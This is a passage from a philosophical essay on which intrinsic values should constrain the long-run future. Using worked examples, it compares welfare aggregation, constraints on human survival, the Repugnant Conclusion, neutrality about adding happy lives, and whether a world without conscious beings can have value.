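# Which Intrinsic Values Should Constrain the Long-Run Future: Welfare, the Existence of Valuers, and Other Basic Goods

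## What it means for a value to constrain the long-run future

Philosophers who write about the long-run future ask what would make the centuries and millennia ahead go well or badly, and which features of them matter for their own sake. They usually start with human extinction. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that many people think extinction would be a catastrophe but agree much less about why. The deaths of billions cannot be the whole reason, since billions will die even if humanity survives. In that case, though, others will come after them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

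In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) describes two kinds of answer to that question. On the welfare aggregation view, the value of humanity's future depends only on how many lives it contains and how well they go. Those who hold additional value views agree that welfare matters but think humanity's continued existence has further value. People disagree in the same way about other things a future might lack, such as variety or great achievement.

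Someone who thinks survival matters in addition to welfare still has to say how it matters. It might be one good among others, so that a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh it. Or it might be a constraint, a requirement that a future, or an action affecting that future, must meet no matter what anyone would gain by violating it.

### Three futures

Suppose the long-run future could turn out in one of three ways. W contains 1,000 units of welfare, all in copies of one happy mind that is not descended from humanity. V contains 900 units, spread over many kinds of lives, including those of humanity's descendants. E contains forests, reefs and art left by earlier people, but no conscious beings, so its welfare is 0. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but the numbers make the trade-offs exact.

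| | W | V | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Someone conscious exists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humanity continues | No | Yes | No |
| There is variety | No | Yes | In species and artworks, not in lives |

V meets all three candidate constraints, and choosing it means giving up 100 units. The total view holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. On this view, W is the best of the three outcomes.

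G. E. Moore made a similar comparison in 1912. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he compared a world containing only pleasure with one that had slightly less pleasure but also contained knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. He thought it absurd to call the pleasure-only world better. Moore was arguing against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and V against W is a harder case than his. If knowledge and love make a life go better for the person who lives it, they are part of that person's welfare, and the figures of 900 and 1,000 already include them. Anyone who prefers V to W therefore needs a value that isn't part of anyone's welfare. The phrase "slightly less" also leaves open how much pleasure Moore would have given up.

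### Final value, valuers and axiology

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, on whichever theory of welfare is correct. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. One way to find such things is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. Eventually there is no further answer, and the last thing named is good for its own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty.

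Many writers call this intrinsic value and use the two terms interchangeably. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate them. Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, depends only on a thing's internal properties, while final value can also depend on its relations to other things. The distinction matters for the long run because a future could match V life for life, and have the same internal properties, even though nobody in it had an ancestor from Earth. Someone who values V partly because humanity continues in it would still think the duplicate lacks something, namely a relation to humanity's past.

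A valuer is a conscious being that can appreciate things or care about them as worthwhile. A being could feel pleasure and pain without being a valuer. The description of W doesn't specify whether its mind loves music, for example, or just feels content. So W meets the requirement that someone conscious exists, but it may not meet the stronger requirement that valuers exist.

An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad in itself and of which outcomes are better than others. Mogensen takes goodness to be agent-neutral, meaning that it doesn't reflect any particular individual's perspective. He assumes that an axiology bears on what people ought to do, but leaves open whether other things do too. A person can therefore agree that W is the better outcome and still think it wrong to bring W about.

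### Five forms a value can take

Let S be the value in question. For survival, set S at 1 if humanity continues and at 0 if it does not.

The most modest proposal is to add survival to the sum. The score of a future is then welfare + *k*S, where *k* is the number of units of welfare that survival is worth. W scores 1,000 and V scores 900 + *k*, so V scores higher only if *k* is above 100. If W had a million units of welfare, *k* would have to be above 999,100. Anyone who picks a finite *k* should therefore accept the end of humanity in exchange for a large enough amount of welfare.

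If survival has lexical priority over welfare, any gain in survival, however small, outweighs any gain in welfare, however large. V is then better than W whether W leads by a million units of welfare or any other number. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If welfare has priority instead, survival only breaks ties, and W is better even if it leads by a single unit. Lexical priority is hardest to accept when S comes in degrees. If S is how long humanity lasts, giving it priority means that one extra day of humanity outranks any amount of happiness.

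A threshold rule avoids that result by maximising welfare subject to S never falling below some level *s*. Suppose S is the number of humanity's descendants and *s* is one billion. Suppose also that V has ten billion descendants, and that a variant of V has two billion and 950 units of welfare. Lexical priority for S ranks V higher because it has more descendants. The threshold rule ranks the variant higher because both futures meet the threshold and the variant has more welfare. W has no descendants of humanity, so it fails under either rule. Defenders of a threshold have to explain why it is set at that level. The rule also gives no way to choose between W and E if they are the only options, because neither reaches the threshold.

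The weighted sum, lexical priority and the threshold are all ways to rank futures. A limit on actions is instead a rule about what people may do, such as "do not destroy S, even to prevent more destruction". Someone who accepts this rule may not end humanity to bring about W, however much welfare W contains. But the rule forbids only destroying, so if humanity were dying out from a disease that nobody caused, nobody would have a duty under the rule to intervene, and W might follow without anyone having broken it.

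Finally, S can be a condition for other goods to count. If welfare counts only where humanity continues, the value of a future is its welfare multiplied by S. V is then worth 900, and W is worth 0 whether it holds a thousand units or a million. Lexical priority for survival also ranks V above W, but the two views disagree when lives go badly enough. Let M be a future in which humanity continues in misery, with a total welfare of −900. If survival is a condition, M is worth −900 and is worse than E. If survival has lexical priority, M is better than E. Welfare can also be a condition for the value of survival. Fanciullo calls theories "conditional value views" if they hold that humanity's survival has its additional value only when the total welfare of the people concerned is not negative.

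| Form | W (1,000) or V (900)? | W (1,000,000) or V (900)? | M (−900) or E (0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term, bonus of 150 | V | W | E |
| Lexical priority for survival | V | V | M |
| Threshold: humanity must continue | V | V | M |
| Limit: do not end humanity | No one may end humanity to reach W | The same | No one may end humanity to reach E |
| Condition: welfare counts only if humanity continues | V | V | E |

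A person who prefers V at 900 to W at 1,000 in the original pair of futures might hold any of these forms, and only their preferences in the extreme cases show which one.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

The idea of a limit on actions owes much to the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as side constraints on what people may do, not as goals for them to pursue. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, one person may not kill an innocent second person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. If the reason not to murder were to reduce the number of murders, the killing would be justified, since it leaves two fewer victims. Nozick's reason is instead that each person has a separate life to lead, and no larger social being bears a loss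 in one life and enjoys the gain in another.

Philip Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) puts the contrast in general form by describing two pacifists who care only about non-violence. One promotes it, and would wage a war to end all wars if that left the world less violent overall. The other instantiates non-violence in her own conduct and refuses to fight even if more violence follows. Pettit's earlier *Consequentialism* (1991) calls this second attitude honouring a value. The two pacifists will often act alike, but not always. Bertrand Russell and the Quakers both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

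Consequentialists think that the right act is the one that best promotes the good, but this leaves open what the good is. Pettit mentions the saving of uninhabited wildernesses as something a consequentialist might promote, so even E could contain something of value on such a theory. A consequentialist could also adopt a weighted sum, a lexical ranking, a threshold or a condition, because each of these concerns which futures are better. Consequentialists cannot adopt the limit on actions without changing it. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that to honour a neutral good is in effect to promote an agent-relative one. For example, someone who honours respect is trying to make sure that she herself shows it, rather than to increase respect in the world.

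Pettit thinks honouring has a drawback, which follows from what it means to call an act right. Suppose I judge that it is right for me to refrain from destroying something. Moral judgements apply to anyone in the same circumstances, so it must also be right for others in my position to refrain. Judging an act right also gives me a reason to prefer that it happens, so I have a reason to prefer that everyone refrains. Suppose, though, that I could get many others to refrain by destroying something myself. My reason for wanting people in general to refrain seems to favour the destruction, and if I put my own conduct first, I appear to treat myself as special. According to Pettit, the defender of honouring can avoid this problem only by making rightness relative to the agent, so that "right for me" gives me a reason but gives you none. He considers this a serious drawback, though not a decisive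 one.

It is not obvious how much of this applies to the survival of humanity. Nozick's constraints protect individual people, each with a life to lead. They would forbid killing people now alive to make room for W, but not a gradual end to humanity in which everyone freely chose to have no children, because that need not violate anyone's rights. Neither humanity nor variety is a person, so an inviolable limit protecting them needs a different justification. There is also only one humanity, so nobody can destroy it to save three others, and the sharpest conflict between promoting and honouring seldom arises for humanity as a whole. It can arise for parts of humanity, such as cultures and languages, and in a different way when people must accept some danger now to avoid a greater one later.

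Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when breaking them is the only way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Losing the whole future would very plausibly count as such a horror, so someone who borrows his constraints cannot assume that they stay absolute in that case.

### Why most defenders of survival offer a defeasible reason

Most philosophers who argue that survival has value of its own do not claim that it overrides everything else. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. He takes no stand on how weighty the resulting reasons are, because he first wants to establish that there are any. Fanciullo quotes him as allowing that the reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants would have lives not worth living. "Outweighed" fits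 the view that survival is a bonus, which misery can outweigh, while "cancelled" fits the view that its value is conditional on decent lives.

Fanciullo finds similar qualifications elsewhere. Samuel Scheffler wants the chain of human generations to continue under conditions in which people can flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that past people's sacrifices for the future of the species will have been worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

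A case of Fanciullo's shows why this caution is needed. In one outcome, people go on being born indefinitely, and every one of them has a miserable life with no chance of improvement. In the other, humanity dies out peacefully because no new people are born. Fanciullo thinks we should clearly choose extinction, and that only a "grossly extreme axiology" could support the opposite choice. An unqualified constraint on survival does support it, as the verdicts on M show. Frick acknowledges that longer human survival might also make the world worse all things considered, for instance by greatly increasing the suffering of other animals, though he sets the possibility aside. Under an unqualified constraint, no amount of such suffering could justify choosing extinction.

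This is a good argument against unqualified constraints, but not against constraints in general. Someone could amend the requirement to read "humanity must continue, in lives worth living". M fails this amended version, which therefore does not require anyone to prefer M to E. V meets it and W does not, even with a million units. The miserable future shows that survival does not take priority over avoiding misery. It does not settle whether enough happiness in W could make up for the end of humanity, and neither does calling the reason to preserve humanity defeasible. As Fanciullo complains, defenders of additional values say little about how large those values are.

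Frick needs an answer less than most, because he also defends a version of the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. He claims only that this holds in many situations and over a wide range of welfare levels. Where it holds, the extra happy lives in W do not make that future better, however many there are, so they are no reason to let humanity end. A fairly modest reason to preserve humanity could then be enough to favour V without any constraint. On the total view, however, each of those lives makes W better.

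## The view that only welfare counts

The total view puts zero at the point below which a life is not worth living. An extra life above zero therefore always raises a future's total, and by the same amount whether a thousand people have lived or a trillion. On this view the worst thing about extinction is the loss of the people who might have lived later, because they vastly outnumber those who are alive at the time.

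### The Argument from Additional Lives

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick calls this case for survival the Argument from Additional Lives. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, an additional life worth living makes the world better.
2. People have a moral reason to make the world better.
3. If humanity survives, a vast number of additional people will have lives worth living.
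4. So people have a strong moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Premise 2 leaves room for other moral reasons, so it does not require strict utilitarianism. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, points out that William MacAskill, a prominent defender of prioritizing the very long-term future, also accepts side constraints against violating people's rights.

Premise 3 is a forecast. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calls it a weak assumption, reasoning that people commonly think even present lives are worthwhile and that a civilisation able to settle other star systems could probably secure at least decent conditions. Mogensen is more cautious. He notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

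Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 1. Gregory Kavka defended it in 1978 by arguing, roughly, that if the lives people already have are valuable because of what they contain, such as enjoyment, activity and love, then a life that starts later and contains the same things should be valuable too. The weak point is the step from valuing a life someone has to wanting more such lives. I may want to save your life for your sake, but there is nobody yet for whose sake I could want a further life to begin.

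If premise 1 is true, the stakes are very large. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the war with survivors is bigger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation lasted a billion years and that time were compressed into one day, the 5,000 years so far would take up less than half a second.

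Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support 10^10 biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people at a time, so more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, he puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second. He concludes that reducing the risk of never settling the supercluster matters more than settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

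Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on the total view. He says it holds on any theory that neither discounts the future nor counts one person's welfare for less because many others are happy too. It can hold even if part of what matters, such as diversity, adds less and less as the population grows, as long as some other significant part keeps adding up.

### Why it matters that someone exists, but not who

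On most theories only conscious beings have welfare, so a future without them has no value on the total view. E, with its forests and artworks, scores 0. It makes no difference who the beings are. The mind in W has no ancestor on Earth, but its 1,000 units count in full. So does the welfare of Bostrom's simulated minds, if they have experiences.

This indifference means that the total view can count against human survival. Mogensen considers the wild animals that human civilisation displaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten billion people at level 50 displace ten trillion animals at level 0.1. The people have 500 billion units of welfare and the animals would have had a trillion, so the total view favours the animals. The real figures might instead favour humanity, since many wild animals may have lives that are not worth living, and Mogensen mentions that only human technology might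 be able to protect the biosphere from the brightening of the Sun in about a billion years. The total view supports human survival only if the future contains more welfare with humanity than without it.

### What each theory of welfare adds

How much welfare a future contains depends on what welfare is. Parfit distinguishes three theories. On hedonism, a life goes better the more happiness and the less misery it contains. On the desire-fulfilment theory, getting what one wants also counts, whether or not it brings happiness. Parfit's example is a scientist who is miserable for most of the time she spends struggling with a problem. A hedonist has to say that she would have been better off struggling less. A desire theorist can say that the struggle was in her interest if solving the problem is what she most wants.

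On the objective-list theory, some things are good for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples include certain kinds of achievement, the mutual love of two adults, having and loving children, developing a full range of abilities, and awareness of beauty. The total view is compatible with any of the three theories. On Parfit's non-hedonist version, the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of "whatever makes life worth living".

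With a rich enough theory of welfare, the total view can often reach the verdicts that others propose constraints to secure. Suppose the figures for V and W measured only pleasure, and V's people also have friendships and knowledge worth 200 units to them, while W's mind has neither. V then totals 1,100 and ranks above W. The objective list also affects what kind of beings a good future needs. A hedonist can be satisfied with beings that merely feel content, but only valuers can appreciate beauty.

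The theory counts a good only as a benefit to someone, though. If a future consisted of endless copies of the single best life, its lack of variety would not make it worse. And unless friendship has some special priority within welfare, enough extra pleasure can make up for the loss of all friendship.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose that in future A, ten billion people all live at level 100, for a total of one trillion. In future Z, everyone lives at level 1, barely above the point where life stops being worth living. If Z has just over a trillion people, its total exceeds A's, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit compares this to a heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which can hold more milk than a few full bottles if the heap is large enough. He named the result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of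 life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He imagines the lives in Z as drab, and in a later paper he wrote that the people there never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes".

A stronger version adds people whose lives are terrible. Ten billion people at level −100 have a combined welfare of minus one trillion. Adding just over two trillion people at level 1 brings the total slightly above one trillion again, so on the total view this future is better than A, in which nobody suffers. Arrhenius (2003) argues in *The very repugnant conclusion* that this is harder to accept than Parfit's original. Reluctance to accept it is also harder to dismiss as snobbery about modest lives, since ten billion people have lives that are much worse than nothing.

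Nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z, because no realistic stock of resources would produce more welfare when spread that thinly. Parfit still thought the comparison was relevant, since people can easily imagine a life barely worth living and can imagine that there are very many of them. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* notes that the total view does not imply that governments should maximise population, since doing so might well lower total welfare. That is a good reply to worries about policy, but Parfit's objection is about which future would be better.

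### People as containers

A different objection is that the total view misunderstands why welfare matters. Parfit quotes a passage by Mackay that compares sentient beings to steam boilers. Mackay says that just as an engineer picks the boilers that turn coal into steam most efficiently, justice will pick the beings that turn resources into happiness most efficiently. Critics say the total view likewise treats people as containers for something valuable. The philosopher Jan Narveson held instead that happiness is good because it is good for people. He also thought that nobody benefits from being created, so creating happy people is morally neutral.

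Parfit replied that causing someone to exist can benefit that person if the life is worth living. If so, a defender of the total view can say that each extra life is good for the person who lives it and that nobody is a mere container for welfare. But according to Bramble, most longtermists think the reason to create happy people is simply that there will be more welfare in the world, and the objection still applies to that view.

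Even if Parfit is right about benefits, the total view would still permit replacing one population with another if total welfare rose by one unit. It gives no extra weight to the people or things that already exist, and I think this is what the container metaphor captures best.

### How defenders of the total view reply

The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues for it in *In Defence of Repugnance*. His argument uses three worlds, which have their own labels here to distinguish them from the futures above.

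| World | Population and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| Middle | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| End | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

Middle seems better than Start, because everyone in Start is better off in Middle and the added people have lives worth living. End seems better than Middle, because the same people have more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, End is better than Start. Similar steps lead to the conclusion that, for any happy world, there is a better one with an enormous population whose members are barely content.

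Huemer also explains why people might wrongly prefer Start. They may compare the two worlds by asking which they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a trillion lives may not feel much different from a billion.

Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion also creates problems. If we rank futures by average welfare, a population of one is better than today's eight billion people if that one person is slightly happier than their average. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 10, lives at level 1 count as −9 each, so Z is worse than A however many people it contains. But lives at level 5 count as −5 each. A million people tortured to level −100 count as −110 million in total, and slightly more than 22 million people at level 5 count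 as even worse. Huemer's blog post *In Defense of Repugnance* calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and describes it as much more ridiculous than the Repugnant Conclusion.

These failures are part of a general problem. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) cites formal proofs that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting some other principle. Arrhenius proved that no population axiology can satisfy five conditions he considers adequate, one of which is to avoid the stronger conclusion. The proofs show that other views have difficulties too, but they do not show that the total view is right, because they leave open which principle to give up.

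Mogensen describes how someone who cares only about welfare could deny that enough lives with only lower pleasures would be better than lives with higher goods. Suppose each life has two scores, (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures higher goods such as understanding and *b* measures lower pleasures. We total each score separately and use *b* only to break ties when the totals for *a* are equal. If everyone in population A scores (100, 0) and everyone in population Z scores (0, 1), adding people to Z can never make it better than A. The drawback is that one person with a positive *a* also outweighs any number of creatures with *a* at zero and *b* slightly below zero, so a single good human life could justify any number of mildly miserable chickens.

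Even if Huemer's argument succeeds, it does not prove that only welfare counts. He compares the worlds solely "with respect to utility" and sets aside freedom, knowledge, justice and virtue as separate values. Someone could agree that End has the better distribution of welfare and still prefer a future like Start for reasons other than welfare.

### The intuition of neutrality

The main alternative to premise 1 is the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Parfit describes two cases that make it attractive. It would clearly be wrong to conceive a child knowing that its life would be short and full of pain that nobody could relieve. Yet many people think that a couple who could have a happy child, without making anyone else worse off, have no moral reason to do so. Mogensen uses "the procreation asymmetry" for the combined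 view that additional bad lives make the world worse but additional good lives do not make it better.

Bramble defends neutrality with two further cases. In one, you have a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody else will ever know about. Putting the wand down and getting on with your life doesn't seem bad, but premise 1 implies that it would be an immense loss. In the other, humanity reaches a utopia with nothing left to discover or achieve, and everyone freely decides to have no children. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this ending, even though it prevents trillions of happy lives. He suggests that extinction in other cases is very sad, like throwing away the treasured possessions of someone who died with no friends or relatives, and that people mistake this sadness for badness.

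The wand is the stronger case because it isolates the extra lives from other factors. The utopian ending adds a unanimous choice and a completed history, either of which might make extinction acceptable even if the missing lives would have been good. A defender of premise 1 can still reply to the wand case that our reactions reflect judgments about blame more than judgments about value, and that we rarely blame people for failing to create others.

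### Why neutrality cannot mean equal value

The economist and philosopher John Broome raised the best-known objection to neutrality. The table gives outcomes that Mogensen uses to explain it, and the numbers represent lifetime welfare.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | Never exists |
| S | 5 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 6 |
| J | 5 | 1 |
| K | 4 | 4 |
| L | 6 | 1 |

Suppose that "neutral" means "equally good". S only adds Beom-seok, with a good life, to R, so R and S are equally good. R and T are equally good for the same reason. Then S and T must be equally good. But T is clearly better than S, because it contains the same people, Beom-seok is better off, and Afryea is no worse off.

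The usual response is that R and S are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This relation is not transitive, so S and T can both be incommensurable with R even though T is better than S. Similarly, two job offers might both be hard to compare with a third even though one pays more than the other.

Broome has a further objection to this version. K is better than J, because the same people exist in both, and in K they have more welfare in total and share it equally. By neutrality, J is not worse than R. So K is not worse than R either, because if it were, J would also be worse than R. But Afryea has one unit less welfare in K than in R, and the only other difference is that K contains an extra happy person, whose addition was supposed to be neutral. The neutral addition has therefore cancelled Afryea's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy"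 because it swallows up bad things.

Broome concludes that neutrality is false. He finds it compelling that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall, which Frick calls the decomposition principle. He adds that greedy neutrality defeats much of the purpose of the original intuition, which was to let people ignore population changes when deciding what to do. Frick rejects the decomposition principle. His Principle of Holistic Neutrality applies to comparisons between whole outcomes, so an extra happy life can be neutral when nothing else changes without this implying anything about what it contributes when something else does.

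Giving up the decomposition principle also helps defenders of neutrality answer the objection that the procreation asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Critics reason that any large future will contain some miserable lives and that, under the asymmetry, the happy ones count for nothing. That argument assumes that bad lives plus neutral lives must add up to something bad. Without the decomposition principle, the assumption fails, and a future with a few miserable people among many happy ones need not be worse than extinction.

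In 2022 Frick changed his mind about cases like K. He now holds that which outcome is better can depend on the available options, and that R is better than K when they are the only two. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise without anybody choosing them. It would be odd if K were no worse than R when K came about by chance, but worse when someone could choose it.

### Neutrality can cancel the value of survival

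Greediness also affects gains, because adding a person can stop a gain to someone else from making an outcome better. L differs from R only in that Afryea is better off by one unit and Beom-seok exists, with a life barely worth living. S is better than L, since it has the same people, more total welfare and perfect equality. By neutrality, S is not better than R. So L cannot be better than R, even though it adds only a gain and a supposedly neutral life. The change from R to L has the same structure as the first step in Huemer's argument, in which everyone gains and happy people are added. Defenders of neutrality can therefore block his route to the Repugnant Conclusion, but only by denying that such a change must be an improvement.

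Mogensen applies the point to human survival. If extra happy lives are neutral, the huge number of them that survival brings could cancel out a modest value for humanity's continued existence, even if every one of those lives is well worth living. So a value that seemed enough to make survival better than extinction may not be enough.

Suppose, for example, that humanity's survival is worth 100 units in itself and brings fifty extra people at welfare level 1, for a gain of 150 units. Suppose instead that the same fifty people live during the present century, at level 10, and that humanity then dies out. Their welfare totals 500 units, so this outcome is better than survival. By neutrality, though, it is no better than extinction without those fifty people. Survival is therefore worse than an outcome that is no better than extinction, so survival cannot be better than extinction either. The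 argument works for any finite value of survival, provided that the fifty lives could be good enough to outweigh it. It fails if survival has lexical priority over welfare, because then no level of welfare for the fifty people could outweigh survival.

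## Whether a world without conscious beings can have value

E, the future with forests, reefs and artworks but no conscious beings, scores zero on the total view. Many people who reject the total view would give it the same score because they think nothing matters unless it matters to someone. On their view, a forest that no one will ever see or live in is neither good nor bad. If they are right, every other value depends on the existence of conscious beings. That seems to make their existence an obvious constraint on the long-run future, but the inference needs an extra premise that the classic texts mostly don't supply.

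### Sidgwick's test and Moore's two worlds

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered the lasting things, other than human qualities, that people commonly judge good. He could find none that seemed good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". His main example was beauty. Sidgwick thought that people who insist beauty is objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

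Sidgwick acknowledged that an artist can devote himself to making beautiful things without considering who will look at them, and that a scholar can care more about the growth of knowledge than about which people have it. He still held that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they lead to happiness or to the perfection of human life. His wording also requires only *possible* contemplation. A painting sealed in a cave meets this requirement if someone could find it. E fails to meet it only if nothing conscious will ever evolve there, so the example must stipulate that nothing will.

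G. E. Moore answered in 1903 that he did consider it rational to aim at unseen beauty. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, he imagined two worlds in which no human being had ever lived or ever could. One had mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other was a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a duty to produce it rather than the ugly one.

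The two worlds do not differ in anything Sidgwick allowed to matter. Neither contains human happiness or excellence, and neither affects anyone, so a preference for the beautiful world must rest on its beauty alone. Since Sidgwick's principle was universal, one counterexample would refute it. But Moore excluded only human observers, and Sidgwick's principle covers any consciousness or feeling, so the counterexample works only if the worlds contain no animals either.

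A harder problem is that readers have to picture the two worlds to judge them, even though Moore can stipulate that nobody sees them. Someone disgusted by the imagined filth may mistake that disgust for a judgement about value. The comparison also shows less than Moore wanted. Even if the beautiful world is better, that could be because ugliness is bad and beauty is neutral, in which case E would still contain nothing good.

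Moore never thought unseen beauty was worth much. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he called its value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 he had moved closer to Sidgwick, and it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, or bad in itself unless it contained some feeling. E therefore has a tiny positive value on his earlier view and none on his later one.

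### Routley's last man

Environmental philosophers use a different test. Richard Routley's *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973) argued that ethics should recognise intrinsic value in nonhuman things, even ones that feel nothing. His best-known example is the last man. In The Ethics Centre's version, *The Last Man on Earth*, one person is left alive and humanity will certainly end with him. He spends his remaining time efficiently and painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. He seems to be doing something wrong, even though there is no other person for him to harm and nobody will later miss what he destroyed.

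Roger Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the last man example does and does not show. As it stands, the example does not show that anything unconscious has value. The man kills animals, and even a painless death can deprive an animal of years of good life, so a hedonist can object to the killing. A test of whether things that feel nothing have value would need the man to destroy only plants and microbes that would have no conscious descendants if he spared them.

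Many people would still feel uneasy about this narrower case, but their unease may be about the man. Pointless destruction can show contempt or arrogance, and an act can be wrong even if it leaves the world no worse. To test this, suppose he dies peacefully and an asteroid burns the last forest a year later. People whose unease disappears were probably reacting to the man's conduct, while those who think this is a loss have some reason to think the forest was valuable in itself. The original example is therefore better evidence that an act can be wrong without wronging any person than it is for the value of E.

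Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, argue against defining value so that it requires human beings. People already understand words like "moral" and "value", and ordinary usage does not restrict them to humans. A definition that adds this restriction is a substantive claim, which others can reject. The same reply applies to defining value as whatever valuers value, so the claim that value depends on valuers needs an argument.

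### Kant on a creation without human beings

Kant makes one such argument in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He writes that without human beings, or rational beings in general, all of creation would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without final purpose". He uses "final purpose" to mean the end that everything else ultimately serves. Being a final purpose is more demanding than having final value, because a thing can be good for its own sake without being what the rest of the world is for.

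Kant argues that a world of lifeless things, or of living things without reason, would have no worth, because no being in it would have "the least concept of what worth is". Adding observers would not give it worth, since looking at a purposeless world gives it no purpose. Adding beings who pursue happiness would not either, because the fact that they want happiness doesn't explain why they should exist. Kant concludes that only a good will, the will of a being who acts freely on moral principles, can give the world a final purpose.

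This requirement is much stronger than Sidgwick's. If the happy mind in W has no concept of morality, Kant would deny that W has a final purpose, just as he would for E.

Kant's reason for denying worth to a world without rational beings is weaker than it looks. Rocks on a planet without minds have mass even though nobody there has a concept of mass. His argument works only if worth, unlike mass, exists because someone thinks or chooses in a certain way. Asking what the world is for also makes most sense if someone made it for a reason, and Kant was building a moral case for belief in God. E might still have value even if nobody made the world and E therefore has no purpose.

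### Korsgaard on valuing as the source of value

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers the premise that Kant's passage lacks. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, reconstructs a Kantian argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the things people pursue are good only under certain conditions, such as human needs and desires.
2. A desire is not enough to make its object good, since people also desire bad things. There has to be a sufficient reason to pursue it.
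3. If the reason depends on some further condition, that condition needs justifying too. A complete justification has to end in something that is good unconditionally.
4. People regard their ends as good when they have chosen them freely and rationally, so they must regard the capacity for rational choice as the source of the value of those ends.

This view is appealing partly because it avoids a problem with each of two rival theories. Korsgaard thinks Moore's theory makes it seem an accident that people are able to care about what is good. A theory on which desire alone makes things good has trouble explaining why a malicious pleasure might be bad in itself. Korsgaard (1983) had already argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that something can be good as an end because of the interest people take in it. Korsgaard (2025), in *The Natural History of the Good*, defends the priority of what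 is good for someone over what is "just-plain-good".

Korsgaard thought that the source of value must itself be valuable. In a passage Ridge quotes in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, she writes that rational nature can play its role only if it is "something of unconditional value". Theunissen disagrees in *The Value of Humanity*, holding that value could come from valuers who have none themselves. Theunissen suspects that people who find this impossible are imagining value as a kind of electrical charge that travels from people to objects. According to Theunissen, Korsgaard later revised her position and held that human beings confer value even on themselves.

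The case of Maria, which Langton (2007) discusses, is a difficulty for that revision. Maria values nothing, including herself, and feels that she is "superfluous, unnecessary". If people have value only because they confer it on themselves, Maria seems to have none, and few would accept that about someone in despair. Scholars also dispute whether the argument is Kant's. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant thought conferring value on things is what makes a person special.

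Even if Korsgaard is right that valuing is the source of value, E might not be worthless. Suppose someone alive today has good reason to want a reef to outlast humanity. The reef may still be valuable after she dies. If value requires a valuer who exists at the same time, nothing in E is good, but if it requires only that someone values the thing at some time, the reef can be good because of what people care about now.

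### Three claims about consciousness and value

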